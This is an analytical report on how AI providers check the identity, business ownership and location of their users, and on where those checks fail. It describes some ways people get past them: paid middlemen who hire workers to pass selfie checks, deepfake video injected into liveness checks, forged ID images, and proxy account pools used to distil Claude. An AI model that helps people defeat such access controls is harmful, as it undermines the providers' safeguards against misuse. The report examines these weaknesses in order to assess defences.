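### The checks on Claude and OpenAI users

Anthropic introduced its identity check in spring 2026. In April a spokesperson said "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour" triggered the check in a small number of cases, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). By June the company presented the check as a form of appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that it applied to a few users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists broader triggers, including access to certain capabilities and "routine platform integrity checks". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy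 policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar saying the June policy change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

Anthropic accepts physical government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, but not photocopies, student cards or digital licences. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* lists the data the privacy policy allows the company to collect, including the document number and a template of the user's facial geometry. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* found no stated retention period for these data beyond what is "reasonably necessary".

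The change described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* covers only consumer accounts. Business plans and the developer platform are under separate commercial terms. However, the help page provides for checking organisations, using a registration number and the ID of whoever completes the form.

OpenAI began asking API customers for ID in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that OpenAI blamed a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its rules. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says that certain products and models may require a check of the business, an individual, or both. OpenAI's list of accepted documents includes residence permits and employment authorisation cards, while Anthropic's list of common examples includes neither. The Indian citizen in Ohio from the previous section could therefore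 show OpenAI a green card.

OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which prevents one willing helper from verifying accounts for hundreds of strangers.

Both companies run separate age checks, which leave much less behind.

| Check | Usual trigger | Evidence | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, identity | Suspicious activity, certain capabilities, routine checks | Physical photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona holds the images, which Anthropic can consult; no published time limit |
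| Claude, age | Signs that the user is under 18 | Selfie, ID or an age-check app | Anthropic receives pass or fail; the checker, Yoti, deletes the images at once |
| OpenAI, identity | Certain products and models | Physical photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona may keep face-scan data for up to three years |
| ChatGPT, age | A prediction that the user is under 18, or local law | Selfie, ID or both | OpenAI receives a date of birth or estimated age; Persona deletes the images within seven days |

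The three-year figure comes from Persona's terms as a user quoted them in *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Persona promised to destroy face-scan data either when verification finished or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on its customer's instructions. The figures for the age checks come from Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Persona carries out both of OpenAI's checks, so the longer period is a record-keeping choice rather than a technical need. OpenAI lets people cover their ID number before uploading a document to prove their age.

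None of these help pages mentions reading a passport's chip. If the checks use only photographs, the companies are relying on weaker evidence than the chip would provide, even when the user has a passport with one.

Passing verification doesn't always lead to access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum user described getting a "Verification Successful" message from Persona in August 2025 and then being refused by OpenAI without a reason. A single complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result, so a wrongly refused user may be unable to get the refusal reversed.

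In October 2026, several Russian users reported losing their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules exclude people located in Russia and other unsupported places, companies registered in or controlled from those places, and those companies' employees. The rules do not exclude people for being Russian citizens.

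Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and the cause is unclear. In a letter to one banned user, it said its staff had reviewed many signals, and some holders of Chinese passports passed the check although China is also unsupported. A passport alone may therefore not determine the outcome. If Anthropic was treating a Russian passport as evidence that its holder was in Russia, it mistakenly inferred location from nationality, the reverse of the mistake of inferring nationality from a network address.

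### Forgeries, deepfakes and borrowed faces

Forged images of identity documents can be very cheap. In February 2024, Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media bought images of fake IDs for $15 each from an underground service and used one, of a British passport, to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. This single case doesn't show how often such checks fail, but image generators have improved a great deal since then.

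Reading the chip would defeat that forgery, but a government can also issue a genuine document to someone using a false identity. In 2009, an undercover investigator for the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, applied for four passports with counterfeit or fraudulently obtained papers and received four genuine passports. In a second round the following year, the State Department issued five of the seven passports that investigators applied for. These tests are old and small, and the department has since tightened its procedures, but they show that a document with a valid government signature can carry a false identity if the issuing office misses the fraud.

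An impostor may try to pass a selfie check with a deepfake, either by showing a fake face to the camera or by feeding prepared video into the software in place of the camera's picture, which is called injection. A liveness check that looks for the edges of a mask or the glare of a screen will find neither in an injected video. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran deepfake attacks against commercial liveness services and found that most had no specific defence against them. The attacks also worked better on some demographic groups than on others. Vendors have since added defences and deepfakes have become far more convincing, so the study is a better guide to the type of weakness than to how often attacks succeed today.

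Face matching error rates differ by race. In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs from US government files. Many of the one-to-one algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. For an access rule, these errors are false acceptances, which make borrowed documents easier to use and leave people in those groups less protected against others using their documents. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the gap for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a likely cause.

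Selfie checks also reject honest users. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an ID, as AI companies do, on 3,991 volunteers. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of people, with no significant difference between demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. At the first product's rate, a provider that checked a million eligible users would reject about 105,000 on the first attempt. Even if most of them passed on a second try, thousands could still have to appeal.

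The hardest case is a real person passing the checks for an account that someone else will use. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) describes middlemen in Russia who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a Claude account verified. They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and in factories, and pay them a little to present their own documents. The prices are weakly sourced, because Life.ru is a Russian site with state funding and was relaying a Telegram channel, and nobody has counted the customers. The method is still plausible. Better document readers and deepfake detectors wouldn't help, because the document is genuine and the live face matches it.

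Providers could make each person hired to pass the checks less useful by limiting everyone to one account and repeating the selfie at unpredictable times. Both measures raise the price for the buyer, the second because the buyer must find the same person again. Honest users would have to take the extra selfies too.

### When the images leak

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had submitted their IDs to appeal a decision about their age. Anthropic describes its own check as an appeal route, so users it flags would similarly have to submit ID to contest a decision.

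People can change a leaked password in a minute, but they can't change their face, and replacing a passport takes time and money. Thieves can also use the stolen pictures for further fraud, since remote checkers ask for an image of a genuine document beside its owner's face. Storing images with an outside specialist such as Persona protects them from a break-in at the AI company, but it also puts the documents of many companies' users in one place. The Next Web reports that researchers found about 2,500 accessible Persona files on a government-authorised server, though it is still unclear how sensitive the files are. That incident was separate from the Discord breach.

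Illinois allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation against companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle one such case. Deleting the images is still the surest protection. A provider that needs to know only that someone passed can keep the result and the date, as Anthropic does for age. The drawback is that the provider can't re-examine the document later if a user appeals or an investigator suspects a forgery.

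### Who should have to show a document

The best argument for checking everyone is that checks triggered by suspicion can miss someone who plans a serious misuse but does nothing suspicious beforehand. Universal checks would also make bans harder to evade, since a banned person would need a new identity, not just a new email address. The market research firm Forrester adds in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that verified identities deter attackers and make it easier to connect one user's activity across accounts.

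Early in 2026 the Trump administration considered making banks collect proof of citizenship from every new customer and perhaps existing ones. Banks objected, despite decades of experience checking documents. Bloomberg Government's *Banks, Treasury Staff Push Back on Citizen-Verification Proposal* (2026) reports that industry groups doubted whether checking immigration status was feasible, and that some career Treasury staff favoured a softer plan. Banks also complained about the expense and paperwork, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station, while immigration advocates predicted that undocumented people would leave the banking system.

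The order that President Trump signed in May was milder. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the order does not require banks to ask every customer about citizenship or immigration status, but envisions banks asking when other signs of risk are present. Lobbying presumably contributed to this result, so it doesn't prove that universal checks were impossible. But if banks found universal checks too burdensome for accounts that hold people's savings, such checks are hard to justify for an AI service that many people use to edit emails.

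Forrester similarly argues that identification checks should be proportionate. Summarising a sports team's tactics needs no more identification than a web search does, and users who resent being asked may move to a competitor or run a model on their own computers. The people most determined to avoid identification have the most reason to switch, so a universal check at one company could drive away honest customers while doing little to stop dishonest ones.

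Anthropic and OpenAI both check only some users, but they do so at different points. OpenAI asks for ID mainly when a customer seeks access to particular products and models, and a customer who fails keeps whatever access they had before. Anthropic does this for certain capabilities too, but it also checks accounts it has flagged, and a user who fails that check can lose access to the whole service. OpenAI's arrangement does less harm to people who are wrongly rejected and gives people less reason to cheat. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) similarly observes that children have less incentive to evade an age check if the restricted version of a service is still good to use.

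Checking identity when a user tries to use a risky capability seems the better option, provided that the capability belongs to a distinct model or setting. If an ordinary chat can become dangerous, the provider has to recognise from the text when to check. The few people who want a restricted capability for harmful purposes are also the most likely to pay a stranger to pass the check for them, and a price of 5,000 roubles will not stop them. For the most dangerous capabilities, a provider therefore needs further evidence that the stranger cannot supply with a selfie, such as an employer's confirmation or a professional record.

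## Who owns a business account and who uses it

An employer's confirmation is useful to a provider only if the employer exists and the person giving it is authorized to speak for the employer. Some access rules also depend on facts about the company itself, especially who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic verify some business customers, mainly by comparing what the applicant submits with official records.

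### How the two companies verify a business

Suppose the forty-person engineering firm wants to use a restricted OpenAI model, and its finance director handles the application. The procedure OpenAI describes would go roughly as follows.

1. She starts from a prompt inside the firm's account and enters its legal name exactly as official records give it, its address, and what it does or plans to do with the model.
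2. If OpenAI asks, she adds a tax or business registration number and current company documents.
3. If OpenAI asks, she also shows that she has authority to complete the verification for the firm.
4. OpenAI may compare the answers with company registers or tax records, examine the documents, and screen the firm for legal and other risks.
5. For some products she must also pass the ID check described in the previous section. Advertising customers need only the business check.
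6. OpenAI approves the firm, declines it or asks for more. Approval for one product or workspace does not necessarily carry over to another.

Anthropic's version is shorter. The applicant gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, then shows a photo ID and may have to take a selfie. The listed reasons for failure include an incorrect registration number, so somebody presumably checks the number against a record. The list of what to prepare does not include ownership records or proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company.

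Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid anyone to accept them for an organisation without legal authority to bind it. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the person signing up states that they have this authority. Such a statement gives the provider a legal claim against someone who lied, but it is weak evidence of authority because anyone can make it.

Passing either company's check is good evidence that a business with this name and number exists. It is weaker evidence that the applicant belongs to the business, because names, addresses and registration numbers are public in many countries and a stranger can copy them. Where a register lists directors, the provider can compare the applicant's ID with the list. That would work for the finance director if she sits on the board, but not for the engineer who set up the account. To fill this gap, OpenAI asks for proof of authority in some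 cases, but it does not publish what it accepts.

OpenAI's limit of one verification per person also constrains anyone who applies through shell companies. Registering a company online in Britain costs about £100, but verifying twenty companies would take twenty willing people with IDs. The limit also burdens an honest accountant who handles the paperwork for a dozen small clients, or a group whose subsidiaries share one director. OpenAI warns that attempting several verifications may block access. Anthropic's help page lists no similar limit.

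Most business accounts are probably checked less thoroughly than this, since both companies use the full procedure only in particular cases. In an ordinary sign-up for Anthropic's developer console, the tax number field is optional and appears only for some addresses, according to Anthropic's *Add or update your Claude Console organization's tax or VAT ID*.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Neither procedure, as published, asks who owns the business. Since September 2025 Anthropic has had a rule that depends on the answer.

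Anthropic had long refused to serve countries including China and Russia, but companies based there could get access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal public ban of this kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder reported that it took effect immediately and also applied to companies controlled from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

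Anthropic's main argument is that a government such as China's can legally compel a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or help its intelligence services, and the company can pass the order to a subsidiary in Dublin, whatever the staff there would prefer. Anthropic also feared that such subsidiaries would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced a revised policy that took effect on November 12 and clarified the regional restriction. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) presented this as a tightening for organisations under Russian control, including those that reach Claude through cloud platforms. However, Meduza compared the May and November versions of the supported-regions page and found them identical, so the revised policy seems to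 have changed little for companies that the restriction already excluded.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) lists four tests, any one of which is enough to exclude a business. A provider can apply some of them more firmly than others.

| Test | Example of an excluded company | What a provider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | One on the Russian company register | Nearly always clear from the register |
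| Headquarters | A Cayman Islands company run from Shanghai | Usually clear for a known firm, easy for a small one to obscure |
| Majority ownership | A Dublin subsidiary of a Chinese group | Clear if every company in the chain publishes its owners |
| Control | A firm whose board a Chinese minority investor appoints | Often depends on private contracts |

The published accounts differ on whose ownership counts. EconoTimes refers to people or organisations located in an unsupported region, while Meduza refers to those *from* one. Suppose a Russian citizen who has lived in Berlin for ten years owns 60% of a German design studio. EconoTimes' version would admit the studio, but Meduza's might exclude it. The 2025 announcement fits EconoTimes' version better, since it was about companies headquartered in unsupported regions and the governments that can compel them. The Russian government has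 much less hold over a Berlin resident than over a company in Moscow, though it may have some through relatives or property. A reviewer who had a shareholder's passport but no evidence of residence would probably apply Meduza's broader restriction.

According to Meduza's summary, the rule also covers employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even when those employees work elsewhere. If a Moscow software company employs a programmer in Tbilisi who pays for a personal Claude subscription, Anthropic sees a Georgian network address and a payment card, but it doesn't see who employs her unless she mentions it or uses a company email address.

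### A chain of three companies

Tallow, an invented customer, makes accounting software in Dublin. Straitway, a holding company in Singapore, owns 60% of Tallow, and Tallow's Irish founders own the rest. Northriver, an industrial group headquartered in Shanghai, owns 70% of Straitway.

One way to calculate Northriver's indirect stake in Tallow is to multiply the percentages along the chain, which gives 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, or 42%. This is Northriver's economic share, the part of Tallow's profit that would reach it if every company paid out everything it earned. By this method, Tallow is not majority-owned from China.

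The other way is to follow the majorities. Northriver can outvote everyone else at Straitway, so it decides how Straitway uses its 60% of Tallow, and the whole 60% counts as Northriver's. The US Treasury's sanctions office calculates indirect ownership this way, but with a threshold of 50% or more, while Anthropic's is more than 50%. The European Union's rules on beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) require multiplying the percentages and checking separately for control. In a single chain, following the majorities covers at least as many companies as multiplying does, because the product of two shares can exceed one half only if each share does.

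Anthropic did not specify a method in its 2025 announcement. This makes no difference for Tallow, since Northriver can plainly control the company and the rule also covers control, but other arrangements are harder to assess.

| Northriver's holdings | Stake by multiplying | Stake by following majorities | Does Northriver control Tallow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of Straitway | 42% | 60% | Yes |
| 70% of Straitway, and 15% of Tallow bought from the founders | 57% | 75% | Yes |
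| 45% of Straitway | 27% | None | It depends |

In the last row, the answer depends on who holds the other 55% of Straitway. If one Singaporean family holds it, that family controls the vote. If several hundred small investors hold it and few of them vote, Northriver will win most votes with its 45%. A shareholders' agreement could also let Northriver appoint three of Straitway's five directors, which lawyers would generally treat as control. Or Northriver could have provided most of Tallow's capital as a loan that it can recall at a month's notice, but lawyers would disagree about whether that counts as control.

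A company can also control another without owning any of its shares. Many Chinese internet businesses listed in New York have a Cayman Islands parent, owned by foreign investors, that has contracts with the operating company in China. The contracts give the parent the operating company's profits and the power to direct it. A calculation based on shares alone would show no connection between the two companies.

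Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines control as more than 50% of voting interests, but only for deciding which of a customer's affiliates the addendum covers. If the regional rule used that definition, Tallow in the last row would be allowed, whatever the shareholders' agreement gave Northriver. Control would also be much easier to check. Without a published definition for the regional rule, two reviewers could reasonably reach opposite decisions on the same company, and a customer cannot tell in advance which to expect.

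A customer's eligibility can also change without Anthropic knowing. If Northriver buys another 6% of Straitway next March, it will hold 51% and Tallow will become ineligible, even though nobody at Tallow has done anything. To catch such changes, Anthropic would need to either repeat the ownership search every few months or require customers by contract to report changes of ownership.

### What registers show about owners

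Company registers are the cheapest evidence. A commercial checker can search them within seconds, and Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* advertises a search from $2 that returns a company's legal status, directors and ultimate owners, with sanctions screening for another 20 cents. Didit sells these checks and has an interest in making them sound thorough. At that price, cost does not prevent a provider from asking about owners, but the search can return only what the underlying registers contain.

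Company registers vary greatly in what they reveal about owners. Britain's Companies House publishes, for free, each company's directors and anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence over it. For many years it accepted these filings without checking the identities of the people named. In November 2025 it began requiring identity checks for new directors and owners, with a transition period for existing ones. The checks make it harder to register invented directors, but a real person can still claim to own shares that they hold for somebody else. In Delaware, where many American businesses are registered, the founding document of a limited liability company need not name its owners.

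Beneficial-ownership registers were supposed to fill that gap, but both the United States and the European Union have scaled back their original plans. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 most small US companies had to tell the Treasury's FinCEN who owned them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must still report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. A federal appeals court upheld the statute in December 2025, so the Treasury could restore the wider requirement. The database would still be of little direct use to an AI company, because it has never been open to the public. Congress limited access to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions that need the data for legally required checks.

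In Europe, the public could search ownership registers until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule allowing this because it intruded disproportionately on owners' privacy. A directive adopted in 2024 restores access for people with a legitimate interest, and member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. Journalists who investigate money laundering qualify, as do businesses that want to keep it out of a planned transaction. An AI provider enforcing its own regional policy has a different purpose, so the authority running a register could reasonably refuse it access. The provider could instead ask the customer for a recent extract from the register, which would shift the work to the customer and exclude customers whose countries issue no such document.

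Even full access to these registers would provide somewhat different information from what Anthropic's rule requires. The registers list people who hold roughly a quarter or more of a company, while the 2025 version of the rule depends on where the parent companies are headquartered and whether they hold a majority. If no person reaches the threshold, as in a group with scattered shareholders, European registers list senior managers instead. Tallow's entry might then name an executive and omit Northriver.

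The legal entity identifier (LEI) fits the rule better. It is a 20-character code for an organisation, created after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could tell which banks owed money to each other. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, oversees the issuers and publishes the full database for free. Each record gives the organisation's legal name, address and register number, which the issuer compares with official sources. Records should also name the direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include the organisation in their consolidated accounts. If all three companies in the example had complete records, anyone could use Tallow's to find Straitway and Northriver.

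The LEI's main weakness is coverage. Companies need one mostly to trade in financial markets, so a software firm with forty staff often has none. Holders must renew every year, and many let the record lapse. A company may also withhold its parent's name, for example when there is a legal obstacle to disclosing it. Accounting rules determine which company counts as the parent, so the side agreement in the last row of the table may or may not appear.

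Anyone can copy an LEI from the public database, so GLEIF has developed a signed digital form, the verifiable LEI or vLEI. An issuer authorised by GLEIF checks an organisation and gives it a credential containing its LEI. Named people can then receive credentials for their roles, such as "chief financial officer of Tallow". When Tallow's finance chief signs an application with the secret key tied to her credential, the provider can trace the signatures from her to Tallow, the issuer and GLEIF, and check that none of the credentials has been revoked.

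This is much better proof of authority than a promise in a contract. When she leaves, Tallow can have her credential revoked, and a provider that checks it again will see that it was revoked. Tallow's software could also carry a credential that the provider tests at request time. But the vLEI adds nothing about owners beyond the ordinary LEI record, and few businesses have a vLEI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions it on its verification page.

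For a provider today, the workable method is probably to ask applicants for a signed ownership statement, compare it with registers where they exist, and fully investigate only large or risky accounts. Tallow would then have to either disclose Northriver and lose access, or lie and run some risk, because a false statement is easier to prove than a vague omission.

### The distillation accounts

The companies that most concern Anthropic would not apply for accounts in their own names. Training a rival model by distillation takes many requests, but they can come from any customer's account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. All three were already ineligible under the regional rule.

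| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's product plans |

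Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, received supporting evidence from other companies. It described commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the operator replaced it.

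The three laboratories did not immediately answer news organisations' requests for comment. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot test its attributions. Its case is stronger against some of the laboratories than others. More than 13 million exchanges, nearly half of which moved to a new Claude model within a day of its release, are hard to explain as casual use. The DeepSeek exchanges are few enough that they could come from a company thoroughly testing a competitor's model, so Anthropic's case there rests more on the content of the prompts and the links between accounts.

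The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. On its own, an account with that history would look like an enthusiastic customer's, and a reviewer would have had no reason to ask who owned it. The accounts became suspicious only when Anthropic compared them.

Organisation verification would have raised the cost of this, but might not have stopped it. If every account had needed a different willing person with an ID, 24,000 accounts would have cost 120 million roubles, a seven-figure sum in dollars, at the 5,000 roubles each that Russian middlemen reportedly charge. A well-funded laboratory could pay that, but finding 24,000 people is slow, and many of them might reveal the scheme. The laboratory would more likely use fewer, larger accounts. A single registered company with real staff and a plausible product could send millions of requests a month without looking odd. Its ownership documents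 would be accurate, because the laboratory would be its customer rather than its owner.

An ownership check examines the company that applies for an account, so it can miss a laboratory that buys answers from a company it does not own. Contracts therefore have to cover use as well as ownership. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids training models on Claude's outputs without permission, coordinating accounts to avoid detection, and giving excluded people access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) go further by barring the use of OpenAI's models to prepare training material for a substitute model, even if another company does the training. Both providers must still detect breaches from traffic.

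### Services that pass users through to a model

Resellers supply both excluded users and excluded laboratories, but many intermediaries do legitimate business. A model router such as OpenRouter lets a developer use dozens of companies' models with one account and one bill. Anthropic allows resale only with its express approval, and unauthorised resale can prompt an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). By November 12 Anthropic had not released the number of these checks or of the accounts it had closed, so nobody outside the company knows how often these measures affect honest customers.

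OpenAI introduced its own approval rule on November 20, 2026. Anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, now needs the company's prior review and approval. Using a model to power an application's own features does not by itself require approval. The rule brings back advance approval for one type of business. According to the policy's changelog, OpenAI once required developers to register their applications but dropped this in November 2022 in favour of monitoring.

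The exception doesn't draw a clear line between applications and intermediaries. A tax program that uses a model to sort receipts is clearly an application, and a service that issues keys and forwards every request is clearly an intermediary. A chat app that adds a logo and a menu of writing styles but forwards each prompt almost unchanged could be either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that even an application that needs no approval must follow the rest of the policy.

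According to *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, an approved intermediary must maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations and coordinate enforcement. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, takes coordinating enforcement to mean that an intermediary must not serve a user who has been banned on another.

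OpenAI delegates this work because the intermediary has evidence that OpenAI lacks. The user logs in to the intermediary, pays it, and connects to it from their own network address (which they may disguise). The intermediary can ask for a company number or an ID before the first request. It can also see when a customer sends similar questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in turn, which none of the three can see alone. If the intermediary passes along only its own key, OpenAI receives none of this information.

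OpenAI can compare traffic across intermediaries. Suppose five routers each have a customer who sends 2,000 similar grading questions a day. No router has much reason for concern, but OpenAI can see 10,000 questions built on one template. It could ask each router about the customer behind them, and routers that kept adequate records could answer.

To ban a user jointly, routers need a shared identifier for that user, which is hard to arrange. If each router labels its users by hashing an internal account number, a user banned on one will have an unrelated label on the next. If the routers all hashed email addresses the same way, the labels would match until the user registered another address. This would also weaken privacy, because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them and look for matches. Checking government ID at every router would be more reliable, but each router would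 then hold documents that are valuable to thieves.

The intermediary's interests also differ from the provider's, because it earns money from the traffic it is supposed to police. Some intermediaries have built their business on not asking users who they are. Huxiu describes b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which lets people log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. It reports more than two million users and a peak of 18.69 billion tokens (the word fragments models process) in one day. An intermediary that doesn't know its users can hardly investigate them, so Huxiu expects b.ai to either change its design or give up OpenAI's models.

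Other resellers do not intend to apply for approval. Huxiu reports that some sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price by drawing on pools of accounts. It cites an audit in which nearly 46% of tests on such services failed to confirm that the advertised model was answering. Customers may not know whose model they are using or which access rules apply to it. To detect these sellers, OpenAI has to rely on the same comparisons of payment, timing and traffic that Anthropic used against the 24,000 accounts.

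An approved intermediary can also report only what it knows about its customers. If one of an approved router's customers is a reseller, the router sees a single company with a valid registration number and heavy traffic, much as OpenAI would have seen the router. The rule's wording requires that reseller to get OpenAI's approval too, but the router is the business best placed to report it and would lose a large customer by doing so.

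## IP addresses, sanctions and a user's location

AI providers refuse service to people in certain countries and to companies whose owners are based there. When a request arrives, they judge the user's country mainly by the IP (Internet Protocol) address, because every request comes with one and looking it up takes almost no effort. The address is a number that routers use to deliver data. It doesn't contain a country or city, so someone has to work those out from other records.

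### From an address to a place

Five regional registries give out blocks of IP addresses to phone companies, cloud companies, universities and other networks, and publish who holds each block. A registry record usually names a country, but this is often the country of the holder's head office. A French hosting company may use part of a block registered in France for machines in Montreal.

Routing data is more up to date. Networks continually announce to their neighbours which address blocks they can deliver to, so anyone who collects these announcements can see which network uses a block today. That identifies the operator but doesn't establish where an address is used, because a large operator may have machines on five continents.

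MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP combine such records with other evidence and sell databases that list a country, city and coordinates for each range of addresses. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) describes some of this evidence. Some networks publish "geofeeds", files that state where they use each range. Operators often put a city or airport code in the names of their machines. Public records also show which equipment sits at internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other.

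### How often the databases are right

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared all four companies' databases with 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries. The observations came from measurement devices that volunteers host and from speed tests that schools run for UNICEF.

| Measure | Range across the four databases |
|---|---|
| Wrong country | Under 1% |
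| Median error, fixed lines | 3–16 km |
| Median error, mobile networks | 179–207 km |
| Error above 100 km, Europe | 9–20% |
| Error above 100 km, the Americas | 8–22% |
| Error above 100 km, Asia | 53–61% |
| Error above 100 km, Africa | 66–72% |

The country figure is good, but it overstates how useful the databases are for enforcing access rules. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared at more than one site, since these probably belonged to VPNs or to carriers that share addresses among customers. This made sense for a study of databases, but it excluded many of the users who are hardest for a provider to locate.

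Country errors also come in clusters. Two of the databases each located 167 Fijian satellite connections in the United States. Most of the other errors were between neighbouring countries, such as Germany and France. Such an error does no harm if the provider serves both countries, but people in a Finnish village would lose service if a database placed them in Russia, which the provider doesn't serve.

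Databases do much worse on servers. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) tested six databases from the same four companies on public servers that network operators run to measure connections. For ordinary (IPv4) addresses, the databases gave the right country for 56% to 96% of servers and the right city for 16% to 78%. IPinfo did best by a wide margin, but Leung and Gasser work for IPinfo and used its measurements to discard servers with false advertised locations, so the size of that lead needs independent confirmation. For the newer IPv6 addresses, even IPinfo got the country right for only 69% of servers.

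### What a delay can prove

Anyone can test a claimed location by sending the machine a short message and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If a reply takes 20 ms, the signal spent at most 10 ms travelling each way, and the machine is within about 2,000 km. If the test was sent from Frankfurt, this rules out New York, which is about 6,200 km away and could not reply in less than 62 ms. A second test narrows the area. If the same machine answers a test from Lisbon in 8 ms, it is within 800 km of Lisbon. Casablanca is within that distance, but the first test excludes it because it is nearly 2,300 km from Frankfurt.

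Delay gives only an upper limit on distance. Cables take detours and busy routers delay messages, so a slow reply may come from a nearby machine. A machine can also wait before replying to seem farther away, but its reply can't arrive sooner than a signal can make the round trip. Radio and satellite links carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so if the route might include one, the safe limit for a 20 ms reply is nearer 3,000 km.

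Leung and Gasser measured reply delays from more than 1,300 servers around the world. Nine of the 18 organisations they checked advertised at least one server in a place that the delays ruled out. One machine had "mct", the airport code for Muscat, in its name, but it replied to a test from North America too quickly to be in Oman.

These measurements locate the machine that replies. Suppose someone in Shanghai uses Claude through a rented server in Los Angeles. Anthropic's test message would go to the rented server, which would answer at once. The measurement would correctly place that server in California, and the time data takes to cross the Pacific would not affect the result.

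A provider could also time the user's own browser, which does have to answer from Shanghai, and treat a large gap between the two times as a sign of a relay. But a slow phone or a poor mobile connection also produces a gap, and even a clear gap doesn't show which country the user is in. The method doesn't work for API traffic, because the program that answers runs on the customer's server.

### Phones, cloud servers and company gateways

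Many users' IP addresses give the wrong location even when the users haven't disguised them. Mobile carriers often put large numbers of phones behind one public address at a gateway that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Nabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the mobile ranges in the geolocation databases covered sites more than 100 km apart. All four databases had similar errors on mobile networks, and IP2Location's paid version did no better there than its free one, so buying better data would probably not help much. Roaming also causes errors. A phone abroad often sends its data through its home carrier, so an American's phone in Dubai may show an American address, although the carrier knows which country the phone is in.

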